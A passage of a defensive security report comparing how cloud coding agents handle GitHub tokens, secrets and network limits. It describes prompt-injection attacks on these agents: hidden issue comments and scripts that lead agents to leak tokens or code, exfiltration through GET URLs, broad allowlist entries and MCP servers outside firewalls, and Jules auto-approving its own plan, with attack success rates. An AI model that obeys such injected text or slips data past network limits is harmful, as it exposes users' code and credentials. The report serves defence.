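The proxy blocks GraphQL requests whatever credential they carry, so familiar commands such as `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail even with a valid token. A developer might reasonably assume that `gh` needs a token and supply one, which leaves a real token on the session machine. If it's a classic personal token, an attacker could copy it and reach all 40 repositories from another computer, where Anthropic's proxy can't restrict access. Anthropic suggests using `gh api` instead, which can call GitHub's REST API without the developer's own token.

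The proxy is also optional in a self-hosted environment, where the customer's deployment supplies the git credentials. Anthropic lists per-session credentials and its own proxy among the options. A company that moves its session machines in-house for better control could end up with a broad, long-lived token on each machine unless it chooses a safer option.

### Limits on which branches the agent can change

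A GitHub token that can change a repository's code can normally change every branch. Restricting an agent to one branch therefore requires another control, such as a check in the vendor's proxy or a rule on GitHub. Without one, an agent working on a side branch could overwrite a colleague's unfinished work or push to `main`, the branch from which many teams release software.

| Product | What the vendor documented about pushes | Date of the page |
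|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch only; the agent can't run `git push` directly | June 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | The configured branch only | 8 October 2025 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | The session's current working branch only | 28 July 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Any branch, but no branch deletions and no tags | 22 November 2026 |
| Cursor cloud agents | The agent pushes its own branch; no enforced limit described | September 2026 |

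GitHub has the strictest arrangement of the three. According to GitHub, Copilot normally gets a new branch prefixed `copilot/` and can push only there. If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. The agent can perform only simple push operations and can't run `git push` or other Git commands itself. A Microsoft training page says the agent's sandbox has read-only access to the repository, which suggests that something outside the sandbox makes the push. If that is right, even an attacker who controls the session machine wouldn't find a credential there that can write to other branches. The page is out of date on at least one other point, so this detail is worth checking.

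Anthropic has instead loosened its limits on pushes. Its October 2025 post said the proxy checks, for example, that a push goes only to the configured branch. On 28 July 2026, its *Configure cloud environments* still stated that `git push` worked only against the session's current working branch. By 22 November 2026, Anthropic had replaced this with a warning that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update. The proxy now rejects only branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a tag (a fixed label, often used to mark a release).

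The documentation changed in the four months between these copies, and neither copy gives a date or a reason. It's unclear whether Anthropic removed the restriction or corrected an inaccurate description. A security team that approved the product in August because of the documented branch limit can no longer rely on that limit. In the running case, a hostile push could reach only the session's own branch according to the earlier text, but according to the later text it could go straight to `main` if the real token permits it and GitHub has no rule against it.

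#### Branch rules on GitHub

Anthropic now tells customers to use GitHub's branch protection rules or rulesets, which are repository or organization settings that GitHub enforces when it receives a push. A common rule requires every change to `main` to go through a pull request. These rules don't depend on the vendor's proxy, so they are also useful for teams that run Codex or Jules, and they stay in force if a vendor changes its documentation again.

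These rules have some gaps:

- **Coverage.** Someone has to set them up. If the company protects `main` only in its most important repository, the other 11 that the vendor's app can access remain open.
- **Administrators.** By default, a branch protection rule doesn't bind the repository's administrators. If an administrator starts the session and the proxy attaches that person's token, a push to `main` may go through. GitHub has an option that removes this exemption.
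- **Other people's branches.** A rule for `main` does nothing for colleagues' working branches. A stricter rule for those is awkward, because the proxy attaches the developer's own credential. GitHub would have trouble blocking the agent without also blocking the developer.

The token's scopes can add another limit. `/web-setup` warns the developer if the copied `gh` token lacks the `workflow` scope, because GitHub can then reject pushes that change GitHub Actions workflow files. Anthropic explains how to add the scope, but for an ordinary bug fix the developer is better off continuing without it, because the jobs in these files often have access to deployment passwords.

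### From 40 repositories to one

The three numbers in the running case depend on what the attacker steals. Assume that the developer's GitHub account can open the same 40 repositories as the SSH key, including the company's 12, and that the developer attached only the repository with the issue to the session. Public repositories don't count, since anyone can read them.

| What the attacker steals | Repositories | How long it works | Further assumptions |
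|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop's SSH key, an OAuth app token or a classic personal token | 40 | Until someone revokes it or it reaches any expiry date the user set | No company policy blocks it |
| A GitHub App's user access token | 12 | Up to 8 hours | The vendor kept the default expiry and didn't narrow the token; the attacker doesn't get the refresh token |
| An installation access token | 12 | Up to 1 hour | The vendor didn't narrow the token |
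| Either GitHub App token, narrowed to one repository | 1 | Up to 8 hours or 1 hour | The vendor asked for the narrower token |
| A scoped credential for a proxy | 1 | While the session lasts | The proxy enforces the limit for git as well as API requests, and stops accepting the credential when the session ends |

The last row needs some caution. Anthropic states that its proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session and refuses downloads of source archives from any others. For git fetches and pushes, it describes the credential as "scoped" but doesn't state the same limit. The most natural reading is that the credential reaches only one repository, but a company that depends on this could test it by asking an agent to clone a second private repository that isn't attached.

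A vendor can also limit a token to one repository without a proxy. GitHub lets a vendor name the permitted repositories each time it requests an installation access token, so even a vendor that puts tokens on the session machine can protect the other 11. An attacker who steals such a token could still use it from any computer for the rest of its one-hour lifetime, with all the permissions the vendor left on it. With the proxy, the attacker has to keep working through the session, where the vendor can inspect requests and shut the session down.

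A session can have access to far fewer repositories than the vendor does. After `/web-setup`, a session on one repository may be able to reach only that repository, while Anthropic's servers hold a token for all 40. A thief who breached Anthropic's token store would get that token. The browser connection avoids this exposure for private repositories outside the company's 12.

For the bug fix in the running case, the developer should therefore connect through the GitHub App, attach only the affected repository and leave `GH_TOKEN` unset. If the company also protects `main` and applies the rule to administrators, an attacker who takes over the session can read that one repository and tamper with its unprotected branches. That could still be serious, because the repository might contain the company's most valuable code or an old commit with a password to another system.

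## Other secrets the work needs

GitHub access gives a session the project's code, but many tasks need other credentials. The project may depend on a private package in the company's registry. Its tests may log in to a database or call another company's API that requires a key. Without these credentials, the installation fails or the agent can't run the tests, and the developer gets back an untested fix.

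The easiest way to supply a credential is as an environment variable, but every command in the session can then read it, and `printenv` lists every variable. A third-party library can read the database password, and so can any command that the agent runs because of a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, its September 2026 advice for developers who build their own agents, warns that keeping a secret in a secrets manager doesn't solve this, because once the manager puts the secret into the agent's environment, code that the agent generates can read it.

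Several vendors let users mark a value as a secret instead of a variable. What this protects against varies a lot between products.

### Secrets that only the setup script receives

Codex has both settings, as of June 2026. Variables last for the whole task, while only the setup script receives secrets. For a private package, it works like this:

1. The user saves the registry's token as a secret in the Codex settings, where OpenAI stores it with an extra layer of encryption.
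2. Codex starts the container, decrypts the token and passes it to the setup script.
3. The script uses the token to download the package.
4. Codex removes the token, and only then does the model start issuing commands.

In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a member of the company's user operations team says that the token passes through a file that Codex deletes right after setup. Codex used to keep secrets in an environment variable for the whole task, but OpenAI changed this to reduce the risk of leaks.

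The token is removed before the agent phase, so a prompt injection in that phase can't steal it. It can still be stolen during setup, because package managers such as npm can run scripts included in the packages they install. Setup has internet access, so a malicious package could read the token and send it away before the model has done anything. Using a token that can only download packages, not publish them, limits the damage.

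The setup script can also leave a copy of the secret behind. The user who started the forum thread had a Go project with private dependencies and wanted the script to run a `git config --global` command that inserts a GitHub token into every GitHub address. That command saves the token as plain text in `.gitconfig` in the home directory. The OpenAI employee advised running the command in the setup script because Codex wipes the variable afterwards, but didn't mention the file.

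OpenAI doesn't state whether such a file survives into the agent phase, but it very probably does. The agent phase needs the installed packages, which are files too. OpenAI also tells users to add a variable to `~/.bashrc`, another file in the home directory, if they want it to last into the agent phase. That advice works only if Codex keeps the files that the script writes. If the file does survive, the token would also be in the cached container that Codex reuses for later tasks, including colleagues' tasks on business and enterprise plans.

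A careful team therefore has the setup script delete the `.gitconfig` entry as its last step. This assumes that the agent can read files the script leaves behind, which the team can test safely by saving a made-up value as a secret, having the script write it to a file, and asking the agent to find it.

Removing secrets early also interferes with legitimate work. In another thread, *Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs*, a user calls this an almost immediate blocker for projects with private dependencies, since the agent can't update them later, and suggests a separate installation script that has the secrets and that the agent can call. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer has Python code that calls paid APIs whenever it runs, so it needs the keys throughout the task. Saving them as ordinary variables would work but give up the protection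 of removing them early.

One reply in that thread suggests having the agent write, but not run, the tests that call outside services. The developer would run them locally after the pull request arrives. This keeps the keys away from the agent, but the developer then runs the agent's code on a machine that has them.

### Hidden from view but still on the machine

Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes three types of secret as of September 2026. One is a build secret, which is available only while Docker builds the session's environment. This suits private packages and resembles the Codex design. Another is an "environment variable", which the agent can see and which is meant for harmless settings.

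A runtime secret is also an environment variable, but Cursor replaces its value with `[REDACTED]` in command results, the chat transcript, commits and commit messages. If the agent runs `printenv`, the model receives the placeholder.

Redaction prevents some common accidents, such as a test that prints a password or an agent that copies a key into a source file. It does much less against an attacker, because a command can send the key to a web address without displaying it. Cursor's agents run all commands automatically and have internet access by default, so the standard settings wouldn't stop the request. Redaction may also miss a key that has been altered. Cursor doesn't explain how it finds secrets in text, but if it looks for the exact characters, a command that prints the key backwards would reveal it to the model.

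GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes a similar arrangement as of June 2026. Copilot gets its secrets as environment variables during both setup and the task itself, and GitHub masks the values in session logs. Masking hides the secrets from people who read the logs, but a command in the session can still read them.

GitHub keeps the agent's secrets separate from those of its other services. Copilot receives only values saved under "Agents" and none of the secrets for GitHub Actions, Codespaces (GitHub's online development machines) or Dependabot (its tool for updating dependencies). Copilot's variables therefore don't include a password used by the company's release job unless an administrator also saves it under Agents.

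GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced this separate list, along with secrets that a whole organization can share, so administrators no longer have to copy a key into each repository. But if an owner picks "All repositories" for a key that only one project needs, Copilot sessions on every other project get it too. The owner can instead select individual repositories, which is safer and hardly more work.

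Secrets whose names begin with `COPILOT_MCP_` go only to MCP servers, so the agent can use a key through a tool without having it as an environment variable. But if the MCP server runs on the session machine, another command there may be able to read the key from the server's memory or settings.

Google offers less for Jules. Its *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025) announced variables that the user saves for a repository and turns on when starting a task. Jules has them for the whole task, and the user can't change that choice partway through. Neither this announcement nor Google's *Environment setup*, as of July 2026, describes a separate kind of secret or any redaction.

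Turning variables on per task is useful because most tasks don't need the payment key or the database password. But a setup script could undermine this. After a successful trial run of the script, Google saves a snapshot of the machine and starts later tasks on the repository from it. If the script has written a key to a file, the key will probably be on the machine in later tasks even when the user leaves the variables off.

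### Keys that a proxy adds outside the machine

In July 2026, Anthropic had no secrets store for Claude Code's cloud sessions and told users not to put credentials in environment variables. By 22 November, it had added network secrets, which extend the credential proxy from GitHub to other services. The user saves a key with the address of the API it belongs to, such as `api.example.com`, and nobody can view the key afterward. When a command in the session sends a request to that address, the proxy adds the key outside the session machine.

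OpenAI recommends the same design to developers, calling it a "credential broker", but its Codex cloud documentation describes only variables and setup secrets.

A user can enter `*.example.com` as the saved address to cover every subdomain, but this is risky if strangers can register subdomains there, as they can at many hosting companies. An attacker could register one and get the agent to send it a request, and the proxy would then deliver the key to the attacker. Anthropic's simpler form, for Team and Enterprise plan members who don't have an organization admin role, accepts only one exact address.

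According to Anthropic, the proxy never adds a network secret to these requests:

- **GitHub.** The GitHub proxy supplies the credentials for these instead.
- **Anthropic's own API**, at `api.anthropic.com`.
- **Public package registries.** These are npm and JSR for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, crates.io for Rust, and the public module proxy for Go.
- **Anything the setup script sends.** Claude Code connects to the proxy when it launches, and the script has finished by then.
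- **Claude Code's telemetry**, meaning the usage data that it exports.

These exceptions make private packages harder to install. Many companies keep theirs on npm's public registry, behind a login, and the proxy doesn't add tokens to requests sent there. If a company runs its own registry at an address reachable from the internet, the proxy can add the token, but not during the setup script, so Claude or a startup hook has to install the package after launch.

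A developer might paste the token into the setup script, which anyone who uses the environment can read. If the script writes the token to a file, that file stays in the snapshot that later sessions start from.

The proxy can't add a password to a database login. It carries only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS), as Anthropic explained in July 2026 in *How agent identity works*, a guide to its Slack integration, Claude Tag. PostgreSQL and most other databases use their own protocols. Running a database of invented records on the session machine avoids the need for a valuable password.

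### Using a key without reading it

As with the GitHub proxy, an attacker who takes over a session can use a hidden key without seeing it. Any command in the session can send a request to the API, and the proxy will add the key because it checks only where the request is going. The attacker can then do whatever the key permits, such as issuing refunds or reading customer records, which arrive on the session machine as readable text.

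The proxy does prevent the attacker from copying the key and using it later from another computer. This helps a great deal when the damage would take time, or when the company notices the attack quickly and deletes the key, but it helps little when one request is enough to do the damage.

Some APIs also let a key create other keys. An attacker could use the hidden key to create a new one and copy it from the API's response. An agent's key therefore shouldn't have permission to manage other keys.

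Hiding a key can also widen the group of people who can use it. A network secret works in every session in its environment, whoever started the session, until someone deletes it. If the company adds one to a shared environment, a contractor who could never obtain the key can ask Claude to make calls with it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes this risk for Claude Tag, where permissions attach to the agent and not to the person asking. Security engineers call it the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses authority its user lacks on that user's behalf.

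### Short-lived identity tokens

A company can avoid storing a key with the vendor if the service accepts proof of identity instead. An identity token is a short message, signed by the vendor, that states which agent run is making the request and who owns it. Cursor's version follows a standard called OpenID Connect, or OIDC, as Cursor's *OIDC tokens* explains. With AWS, the exchange works as follows:

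1. An administrator at the company tells AWS to trust tokens signed by Cursor and specifies which token holders may use a role, a named set of permissions.
2. During the session, the agent requests a token for AWS through a local socket.
3. Cursor signs a token that is valid for 5 minutes.
4. The agent sends the token to AWS, which checks it and returns temporary credentials for the role.

The token identifies the whole run, so any program that can reach the socket, including a malicious package, can get one. An attacker can't get a token for someone else's run this way but can use everything the role allows.

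Despite the 5-minute limit, an attacker can request new tokens for as long as the session lasts, and the credentials that AWS returns can outlive the token. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a similar system for Claude Tag in which, as of September 2026, these credentials last one hour. Cursor's design sends the AWS credentials to the session machine, where an attacker can copy them.

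The administrator's rule in the first step is easy to get wrong. Every Cursor customer's tokens come from the same issuer, and those for AWS normally name the same recipient, so neither detail shows which company a token belongs to. Cursor's example rule accepts any owner whose identifier begins with `user:`. If copied unchanged, it would apparently let a user at another company take on the role if they knew its name. Cursor tells administrators to restrict the rule to a particular user or team, and the company should do so before giving the role any sensitive permissions. Anthropic requires a check on the organization for the same reason.

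Cognition also uses identity tokens, and each session of its coding agent, Devin, receives one automatically. Anthropic's system for Claude Tag combines the token with a proxy. The proxy exchanges the token outside the sandbox and attaches the resulting credential to the request, so there is nothing on the machine to copy. As of September 2026, the system was in public beta and worked only in Slack channels.

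### A payment key under each design

Suppose the issue in the running example is that the company's shop refunds one cent too little. To check a fix, the test suite has to send a refund request to the payment provider. The provider offers a practice version of its service, with invented cards and no real money, and the only way to log in to it is with a test key.

| Design | Where the key is while the agent works | Can the agent run the refund test? | What an attacker in the session can do |
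|---|---|---|---|
| Codex setup secret | Deleted, unless the setup script saved it | No | Nothing, if no copy remains |
| Cursor runtime secret | In a variable on the session machine | Yes | Copy the key and use it anywhere until the company cancels it |
| Anthropic network secret | On Anthropic's servers | Yes | Make any call the key permits, from within the session |
| Identity token and a company gateway | On the company's gateway | Yes | Make the calls that the gateway allows |

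With Codex, the setup script could use the key to record a few of the provider's answers, and the agent could test against the recordings. This works if the provider's answers don't need to change with the fix. Recordings often include the original request and its key, so the script has to remove the key. If the developer instead saves the key as an ordinary variable and allows network access to the provider, the real test will run, but the key is as exposed as it would be in Cursor.

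With Cursor, the test runs without special preparation. If the test prints the key, the model receives `[REDACTED]` instead, but a malicious package in the project could still send the real value elsewhere.

Anthropic's design may need a small workaround because payment libraries often refuse to start without a key. The developer would give the library a dummy key and check that the proxy replaces it with the real one.

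The provider doesn't accept the identity token, but the agent could exchange it for the key at a secrets manager such as Vault. In HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, an example agent is allowed to read only one stored secret, although the employee it works for can also read production secrets. This restriction limits which key the agent gets, but the key still ends up on the session machine.

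The company can limit what agents do with its payment key by running a gateway, a small server that checks the token, adds the key and forwards the request. The company can program the gateway to allow refunds up to ten euros and reject everything else, a restriction that the payment provider's own keys may not offer. But a gateway is a lot of work to build and maintain for a test key. If the provider lets the company create a separate test key for agents that only permits refunds, a network secret is probably good enough.

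A live key would be a mistake under any design that lets the agent run the refund test. Even without an attacker, an agent that reruns the test twenty times because it keeps failing would send twenty real refunds.

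## Hostile instructions and outgoing network traffic

A cloud session gives an attacker less to steal, but it doesn't make the model better at resisting hostile text. The model receives the same issue, source files and command output wherever the commands run. If it follows a hostile instruction, the damage depends on what the session can reach and where it can send data.

### How hostile text reaches the agent

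On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue or post a comment. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people use this access to attack other people's agents. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives in full. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which are notes in the source text that don't appear on the page.

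They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted agents that sort issues, review changes or run automated jobs for a project's maintainers. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report on Google's `gemini-cli` project. A hidden comment in it told the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to copy a GitHub token to where a later step could leak it.

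These numbers leave out attacks written in plain view, which are much harder to count. When Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text by keyword, they were left with 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of an attack in which nothing is hidden. The attacker opens an issue saying that a script causes a 404 error and asking the reader to run it and provide the output. The script sends the repository's latest commit to an outside server. The request resembles many genuine bug reports, so an agent that runs the script is doing what a helpful developer might do.

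Hostile instructions can still reach an agent working on a private repository, even though strangers can't open issues there. Employees paste customers' bug reports into issues, and the agent also reads web pages, the documentation of outside packages, and error messages from other people's code.

### Three conditions for a leak

Hostile text can make an agent leak private data only if the agent has access to that data and a way to send it to the attacker. Software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term that security researcher Johann Rehberger also uses in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the leak.

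Moving to a cloud session reduces only the private data that the agent can reach. The SSH key and the customer records stay on the laptop, but the session still needs the repository's code and may hold secrets that the user supplied. Protecting that code and those secrets depends mainly on limiting outgoing traffic.

*The Framing Gap* (2026), a paper on data theft through AI agents, explains why limits on destinations are more reliable than other defences. A model told not to disclose secrets can fail to recognize a disclosure if an attacker words the request to look like part of the task. A filter on outgoing data can miss a secret if the attacker tells the model to encode it. An allowlist restricts only where data can go, so it doesn't depend on detecting the disclosure or the secret.

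The paper's other robust defence is capability isolation, which means keeping the secret away from the component that the attacker can influence. Leaving the SSH key on the laptop and using a credential proxy both do this. But isolation can't protect the code itself, since the agent has to read it to fix the bug, so the allowlist is the most important defence for the code.

Blocking a leak doesn't make an injected agent harmless, because it can still put harmful code into a pull request.

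### Network defaults in the five products

The products differ most in what they allow by default. The third column below shows what would probably happen if the agent ran a script like the one in OpenAI's example and the attacker's server wasn't on any allowlist.

| Product | Default while the agent works | The script's request | Vendor's page and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | No internet access | Fails | OpenAI, 9 May 2026 |
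| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall with a recommended allowlist | Fails, and Copilot adds a warning to the pull request | GitHub, 25 August 2026 |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Package registries and other listed hosts | Fails | Anthropic, 22 November 2026 |
| Cursor cloud agents | Any host | Succeeds | Cursor, 3 September 2026 |
| Jules | Internet access, with no allowlist described | Succeeds | Google, 30 July 2026 |

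Codex has the safest default, but under it the agent can't download a missing package or look up documentation during a task. Users can turn on internet access for an environment and then choose an empty allowlist, a preset called "Common dependencies", or all domains.

Copilot's recommended list covers the usual sources of operating-system packages, containers and programming libraries. It also includes certificate authorities and the hosts that supply browsers for Playwright, a browser-automation tool. Copilot's warning about a blocked request includes the address and the command that made it, which gives the reviewer good reason to examine the session.

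Anthropic's default network access level is "Limited", with the option to allow package managers turned on. The other levels are "None" and "Full". Changes to these settings reach running sessions within about a minute, so a user who sees something suspicious can narrow the allowlist without starting a new session.

Cursor lets customers allow all network access, a default list of destinations plus their own entries, or only their own entries. A company with private code should probably change Cursor's default setting before its first session.

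A company also needs to know who can loosen these settings. By default, the administrators of a GitHub repository can turn off its firewall or allow more hosts, but the organization's owners can prevent both. In Cursor, a user's own setting overrides the team's default unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan locks the setting. Anthropic doesn't let administrators apply a company-wide allowlist to members' personal environments. An owner can create a shared environment with a strict list, but members can apparently still choose a personal one with wider access.

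### What an allowlist leaves open

An allowlist usually checks the host name in each request. It doesn't identify who will receive the data at that host, which is a problem when thousands of customers share one service.

Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, keeps files in "buckets", which anyone with an Amazon account can create. Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to one of these buckets, so a team that limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses has to add that bucket's address. Cursor warns against broadening the entry to `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, because that wildcard would allow traffic to every bucket in the region, including any that an attacker has created to receive stolen data.

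As of 22 November 2026, Anthropic's default list has an even broader entry, `*.amazonaws.com`, which covers S3 buckets in every region and many other Amazon services. The list also includes `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which cover storage at Google and Cloudflare, and hosts belonging to Datadog and Honeycomb, two monitoring services that collect data from their customers' software.

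These entries are presumably there because software builds often download files from such services. Anthropic also sends the session's outgoing traffic through a security proxy that it says protects against malicious requests. The proxy may stop some uploads, but Anthropic doesn't explain what it considers malicious. A company with sensitive code should therefore assume that a session with the default settings could send data to a stranger's bucket.

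Codex's optional preset has a similar weakness. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison counted 71 domains in the 2025 preset and warned that any of them might offer a way to send data out. The May 2026 version also has 71, and several, such as `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `sourceforge.net`, let anyone open an account and publish files.

A shorter list of allowed hosts reduces the risk of exfiltration. In Claude's settings, the user can clear the package-manager box and list only the hosts the project needs, which for a simple JavaScript project might be just `registry.npmjs.org`. Exfiltration is still possible because even that registry accepts uploads from its users.

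Copilot can restrict a rule to part of a website. In GitHub's example, an entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` doesn't allow access to `project-2` on the same host. But a plain domain in Copilot's list covers all its subdomains, so an administrator could create the opening that Cursor warns about by entering a storage provider's domain, even without a wildcard.

#### Traffic that skips the list

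Some traffic from a Claude session, including GitHub traffic, doesn't go through the allowlist. Anything that an agent following injected instructions pushes or posts to a public GitHub repository is visible to everyone, including the attacker, while only people with access can see what it sends to a private one.

Connectors also bypass the list. A connector that can send messages or create shared documents can also send data out, so it makes sense to turn it off for any session that reads text from strangers.

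Saving a network secret also lets the session reach the host it belongs to, even if the network level would otherwise block that host. A developer who adds a payment provider's key therefore doesn't need to add the provider to the allowlist, but might not realize that the session can now reach it.

The connection to the model has to stay open too. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Code can still communicate with the Anthropic API when network access is disabled, and that data may leave the virtual machine this way. Such data would normally go to Anthropic, which already receives the code that the model reads, so an attacker would need some way to collect it from there. The warning doesn't cover whether a session can send requests with another customer's API key, but a customer could ask Anthropic.

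Other vendors have similar exceptions. Cursor keeps its own services and code hosts reachable even in its strictest mode, and Copilot can always reach the GitHub hosts it works with. A tunnel to a private service adds another destination.

#### Programs outside Copilot's firewall

Copilot's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool. GitHub says it doesn't cover MCP servers or anything started in the setup steps. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution.

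A malicious package that runs during setup can therefore contact any host. If the setup steps start a test server and leave it running, that server is also outside the firewall, and the agent may be able to send data through it. An MCP server that fetches web pages is riskier still, because it could let the agent reach addresses that the firewall would block from the shell. Before adding an MCP server, a team should check whether any of the server's tools accept a web address.

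Anthropic applies its limits outside the program that sends the request. All outgoing internet traffic from a session on its machines passes through the security proxy, whether it comes from the agent, a package or a test server. This design is stronger, although Anthropic's broad default list reduces the advantage.

### Read-only requests and the Jules findings

Another Codex setting limits web requests to three methods. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS retrieves the list of methods a server accepts. The setting blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, which programs use to submit, change or delete data.

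The script in OpenAI's example uses POST, so this limit would stop it even if the attacker's server were on the allowlist. It would also stop ordinary file uploads and new comments on websites. Willison thought the limit wise because he didn't trust all 71 domains.

But a GET request can carry data too, because the sender chooses the address. If an agent adds a password to the end of a web address and opens it, the server's owner can find the password in the log. Addresses can't be very long, so stealing a large codebase this way would take many requests, but an API key easily fits in one.

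Rehberger demonstrated this kind of leak in Jules in May 2025. He placed hostile text where Jules would read it, including in a GitHub issue, and got Jules to put private data in requests for an image or a web page. One test leaked an entire source file.

Jules normally shows the user a plan before it starts changing code, but these leaks happened before the plan appeared. The approval step offered limited protection because Jules approved its own plan if the user didn't respond within 30 seconds, a limit later raised to two minutes.

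Rehberger reported the problems to Google on 21 May 2025, the day after the public beta began. When he published them, shortly after Jules left beta that August, he wrote that, as far as he could tell, Google hadn't fully fixed them. Google had asked to see his articles in advance but hadn't told him their current status. He recommended a configurable allowlist like the one in Codex.

In its FAQ a year later, Google still described a virtual machine with internet access and mentioned no allowlist. It told users to take the same precautions as on any public or shared computer. Google may have fixed the specific leaks without announcing it, but anyone finishing work in Jules before it closes should assume the network is open.

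The limit on HTTP methods works best with a short allowlist, because data in a URL reaches an attacker only if the attacker can read the logs of a permitted host. The limit can also break legitimate work, because Git uses POST even to download code over HTTPS. A project that fetches libraries directly from Git repositories should do so in the setup script.

### Filters on what the agent reads

GitHub also filters Copilot's input. According to GitHub, as of June 2026, only people with write access to a repository can start the agent, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, from issues before passing them to the agent. Automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or after an event, by default ignore events from people without write access.

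Removing hidden text seems to work well against the attacks it targets. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. After they removed the HTML comments, none of the models carried out any of the attacks. The filter takes little effort, and every vendor whose agents read GitHub issues should probably have one.

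However, it would break some legitimate projects. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for AI agents in issues, pull requests and comments, and two thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents. In ten projects, hidden markers recorded approvals or bypassed checks. Anyone who can comment can copy such a marker, so those ten projects would be safer without them.

GitHub's filter may not always have blocked hidden comments. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reported in April 2026 that researchers had used a hidden comment in an issue to make Copilot's agent leak credentials through an ordinary push, which the firewall permits. GitHub first called this a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid a bounty. GitHub's June description of the filter suggests the same comment would no longer reach the agent.

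Hidden-text filters also can't stop instructions written in plain view. GitHub promises to ignore outsiders' comments but doesn't say that it ignores issues they write, and maintainers often want an agent to fix what an outsider has reported. If a maintainer assigns Copilot the issue from OpenAI's example, the visible instruction would probably pass the filter.

Issue filtering also doesn't stop attacks in files already in the repository or in a package. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested such attacks by planting them in configuration and test files and then giving agents routine tasks. The results below are for the paper's standard wording of each request.

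| Agent and model | Attack succeeded while preparing the environment | Attack succeeded while running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. But Codex and OpenCode differed widely on the test task even though both used GPT-5.4, which suggests that the program around the model matters a lot. On that task, where an alert was most needed, Codex with GPT-5.5 raised one in only 2.5 percent of runs. The researchers ran the agents in their own containers, so these rates don't reflect the network limits of a vendor's cloud service.

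### How often injections succeed against newer models

Anthropic published more recent measurements in the Claude Opus 5 system card, the safety report released with the model in July 2026. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through repeated attempts. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic then ran it on the same scenarios against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario.

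Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", which inspect the results of commands and other tools for injected instructions before the model acts on them. These are the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
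|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |

For Opus 5 with probes, about 14 of 8,000 attempts (0.18 percent) succeeded, all in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Nearly 2 percent of attempts in those 4 scenarios succeeded, and none did in the other 36. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any particular project, because a company doesn't know which kind of scenario its own work resembles.

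The choice of model matters a lot. Opus 4.8 without extended thinking or probes failed in 17.44 percent of attempts, about 40 times the rate for Opus 5 in the same mode. A team that keeps an older model to save money may be accepting much more risk from hostile text.

The test is harsher than most real attacks in that the attacker knew the scenarios and could try 200 times. But it may be too easy, because the attacker trained on earlier models and not on Opus 5. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its planned public bug bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready when the company published the results.

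An earlier result is a good reason not to rely on a single number. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a constrained coding environment. The later Opus 4.8 did far worse in the July test. The difference is more likely due to a stronger attacker or harder scenarios than to a sudden decline in the models.

The system card also compares vendors' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios that include coding, other tools and control of a computer's screen. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent against Opus 5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra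 safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

Even the lowest of these rates is too high to justify going without network limits. Attackers can post the same text in thousands of places at almost no cost, and the attack succeeds if just one agent with access to something valuable follows it.

### Network settings for the running case

The fix in the running case needs little internet access. The setup script can install the project's packages, and the refund test needs only the payment provider's practice service.

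In Codex, the developer can leave internet access off unless the agent has to run the refund test, and then allow only the provider's address. Limiting HTTP methods won't help, because a refund request almost certainly uses POST.

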